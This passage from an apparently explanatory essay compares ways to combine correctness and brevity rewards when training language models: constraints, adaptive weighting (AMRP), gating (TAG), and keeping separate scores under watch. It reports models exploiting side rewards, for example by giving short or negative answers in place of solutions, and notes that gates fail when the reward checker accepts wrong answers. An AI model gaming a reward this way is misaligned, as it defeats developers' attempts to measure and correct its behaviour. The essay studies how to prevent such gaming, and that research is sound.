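A designer who wants brevity only up to a point can state it as a constraint: be as accurate as possible, provided that at least half the answers are short. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed constraints in 2024 as a way to stop training from pushing rewards too far. In Li and colleagues' adaptation, the reward is

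$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + \nu R_{\text{short}},$$

and the weight $\nu$ changes after every batch:

$$\nu \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \nu + 0.05\,(0.5 - \text{share of short answers})\}.$$

The weight rises while fewer than half the answers are short and falls once more than half are. It reached zero within about twenty steps, and from then on the model trained on correctness alone.

The larger Qwen model still didn't recover in the negative-answer test, and at the end it gave a negative answer 92 per cent of the time. By the time the weight reached zero, the model had probably stopped writing solutions, so the correctness reward had almost nothing to reinforce. The same method did better on two Llama models with the brevity reward, where accuracy stayed above 0.6, compared with 0.766 for correctness alone.

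Li and colleagues constrained the side goal. A designer could instead constrain the main goal, asking for the shortest answers that keep accuracy above a set level. This seems closer to what most people would want, but Li and colleagues didn't test it.

Giving credit only when an answer earns both rewards, for correctness and for brevity, failed because it denies credit to long correct answers as well as short wrong ones. A long, careful solution then scores no better than a mistake, while a quick guess is sometimes both short and right. When each reward can only be 0 or 1, a geometric mean is the same rule, because a single zero makes the result zero. The geometric mean can therefore work well for ranking universities, nearly all of which have some score on every measure, but be useless for training a model that rarely earns both rewards at once.

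### Weights that change during training

Yuan and colleagues keep the weighted sum but recalculate its weights as training goes on. Their method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), multiplies three numbers for each reward:

$$S_i = \ln\!\left(1+e^{5(\bar\mu-\mu_i)}\right), \quad V_i = 1+\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}, \quad P_i = \ln\!\left(1+e^{-5\Delta_i}\right).$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the reward's recent average, $\bar\mu$ is the average over all the rewards, $\sigma_i$ is the reward's recent standard deviation and $\Delta_i$ is its latest improvement. The product $S_iV_iP_i$ is large for a reward that lags behind the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving. AMRP then scales the products so that the weights average 1.

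In the maths run that went wrong, accuracy had fallen to 0.09 while format and length were about 0.94 each. If those averages held steady and each reward were 0 or 1, AMRP would give accuracy a weight of about 2.87 and format and length about 0.06 each.

The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 86.6 on the MATH test after training with AMRP, compared with 72.0 after training with fixed equal weights. The untrained model already scored 86.4, so on this test AMRP mostly prevented the loss of accuracy seen with equal weights. But on AIME, AMRP raised the model's score from 26.0 before training to 32.0.

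AMRP scored lower on the average of all three dimensions, 66.75 against 75.35, because it gained 23 points of accuracy but lost about 24 on format and 25 on length. So it is better only for someone who values accuracy at least 2.1 times as much as each of the others. Most people who want their maths problems solved probably do, but an equally weighted average doesn't reflect that. The advantage was clearer for a Llama model that answered questions with citations. On one set of questions, its correctness was 65.3 with AMRP and 14.8 with fixed weights, and its citations were better too.

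AMRP assumes that a reward that is behind should get more weight. That works when the hard goal is also the important one. Li and colleagues' smaller Qwen model began with 6.8 per cent of its answers correct and 0.7 per cent negative. By my reading of those formulas, the pointless reward for negative answers would have started with more than three times the weight of correctness. AMRP does allow a fixed preference on top of the adaptive weights. Accuracy was slightly higher with this setup (60.2) than when the same preference was used only as a starting point (57.4).

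People could also exploit adaptive weights more easily than a model in training could. A squadron commander who knew that headquarters raised the points for whatever was lagging could hold back improvements until they were worth more, much as one commander did with his stock of suggestions.

### Gating

Gating gives credit on one dimension only when another, more important one is satisfied. Liu and colleagues rewarded a short answer only if it was also correct:

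$$\tilde R_{\text{short}} = \begin{cases} R_{\text{short}} & \text{if } R_{\text{correct}} = 1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The model still got its usual point for a correct answer of any length, unlike under the all-or-nothing rule. With GDPO, gating raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above the untrained model's 55.4, but the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. With ordinary GRPO, that share rose to 29.2 per cent and accuracy reached only 53.3. Once the gate was in place, lowering the weight on length steadily lengthened the answers, as designers expect.

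Li and colleagues' version, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), puts the whole reward into one formula:

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} \times \frac{1+\lambda R_{\text{short}}}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct one 0.5 and a short correct one 1. If every answer in a group is wrong, they all earn 0, so the model learns nothing from that group, including guessing. Li and colleagues proved that in their two-behaviour model, solutions come to dominate from any starting point, as long as they sometimes succeed.

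With gating, the larger Qwen model solved 58.1 per cent of problems, compared with 63.4 per cent when trained on correctness alone, and its answers were 44 per cent shorter. Gating reduced accuracy more on the two Llama models, to 0.657 and 0.627, compared with 0.766 for correctness alone, so it isn't clear that gating beat the constraint there. The smaller Qwen model also gave short wrong answers 39 per cent of the time with gating, up from about 7 per cent with correctness alone, even though these answers earned no reward. Learning to shorten correct solutions seems to have also led the model to cut short some that needed more work.

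A gate requires less of its designers than a full set of weights, because they have to decide which goal comes first but not how many tokens an error is worth. The remaining weight, $\lambda$, had little effect on accuracy, which stayed between 0.254 and 0.282 as $\lambda$ varied from 0.25 to 4.

The gate is only as reliable as the measure it depends on. If a department paid for research only when a lecturer's questionnaire scores were high enough, she would have more reason to court good reviews. A marking program that accepts some wrong answers would open the gate for those answers too. Li and colleagues try to find a trustworthy measure by training briefly on each reward alone. They choose the one that changes the model's behaviour least, because they expect exploitable rewards to produce strange new behaviour. This test selected correctness in every setting they tried. But a reward that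 nearly every answer already earns, such as one for writing in English, would hardly change the model. The test would then select that reward, and the gate would almost always be open. Li and colleagues caution that a small change doesn't guarantee that a reward matches what people want.

### When several goals matter equally

Gating does not solve the problem of the robot that serves two villages. If the robot gets credit for serving village B only after serving village A, the rule puts A first. If credit for each village depends on serving the other, the robot gets credit only for serving both, so a robot that has learned to serve one village has no reason to prefer that to serving neither. Li and colleagues leave the case of several main goals to future work.

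Normalisation stops a reward from dominating the total just because it has the widest spread, but it can't remove the trade-off between rewards, as Liu and colleagues' programming experiment shows. They rewarded a model for passing tests and for short correct programs, then added a reward for programs that ran without crashing. With GDPO, on one set of problems, the share of crashing programs fell from 36.2 to 28.0 per cent, but the share of tests passed also fell, from 48.4 to 45.1 per cent. Whether fewer crashes are worth fewer passed tests depends on what the program is for.

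Developers can keep the scores separate when they monitor training, as the World Bank did with its ranking, even if the optimiser needs a single number. In Yuan and colleagues' failed run, anyone following accuracy on its own chart could have seen it collapse and stopped the training.

Developers can also train several models under different rules and choose between them once they are trained, as the planners in Roijers and colleagues' paper chose between complete plans for a train line. This takes several times as much computing. Liu and colleagues already have two such models. One solves 53.1 per cent of AIME problems and almost never exceeds the length limit, while the other solves 57.7 per cent and exceeds the limit on one answer in eight. A company that pays for every token and a student who is stuck on a proof could each pick the model that suits them without needing to know how its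 objectives were weighted.
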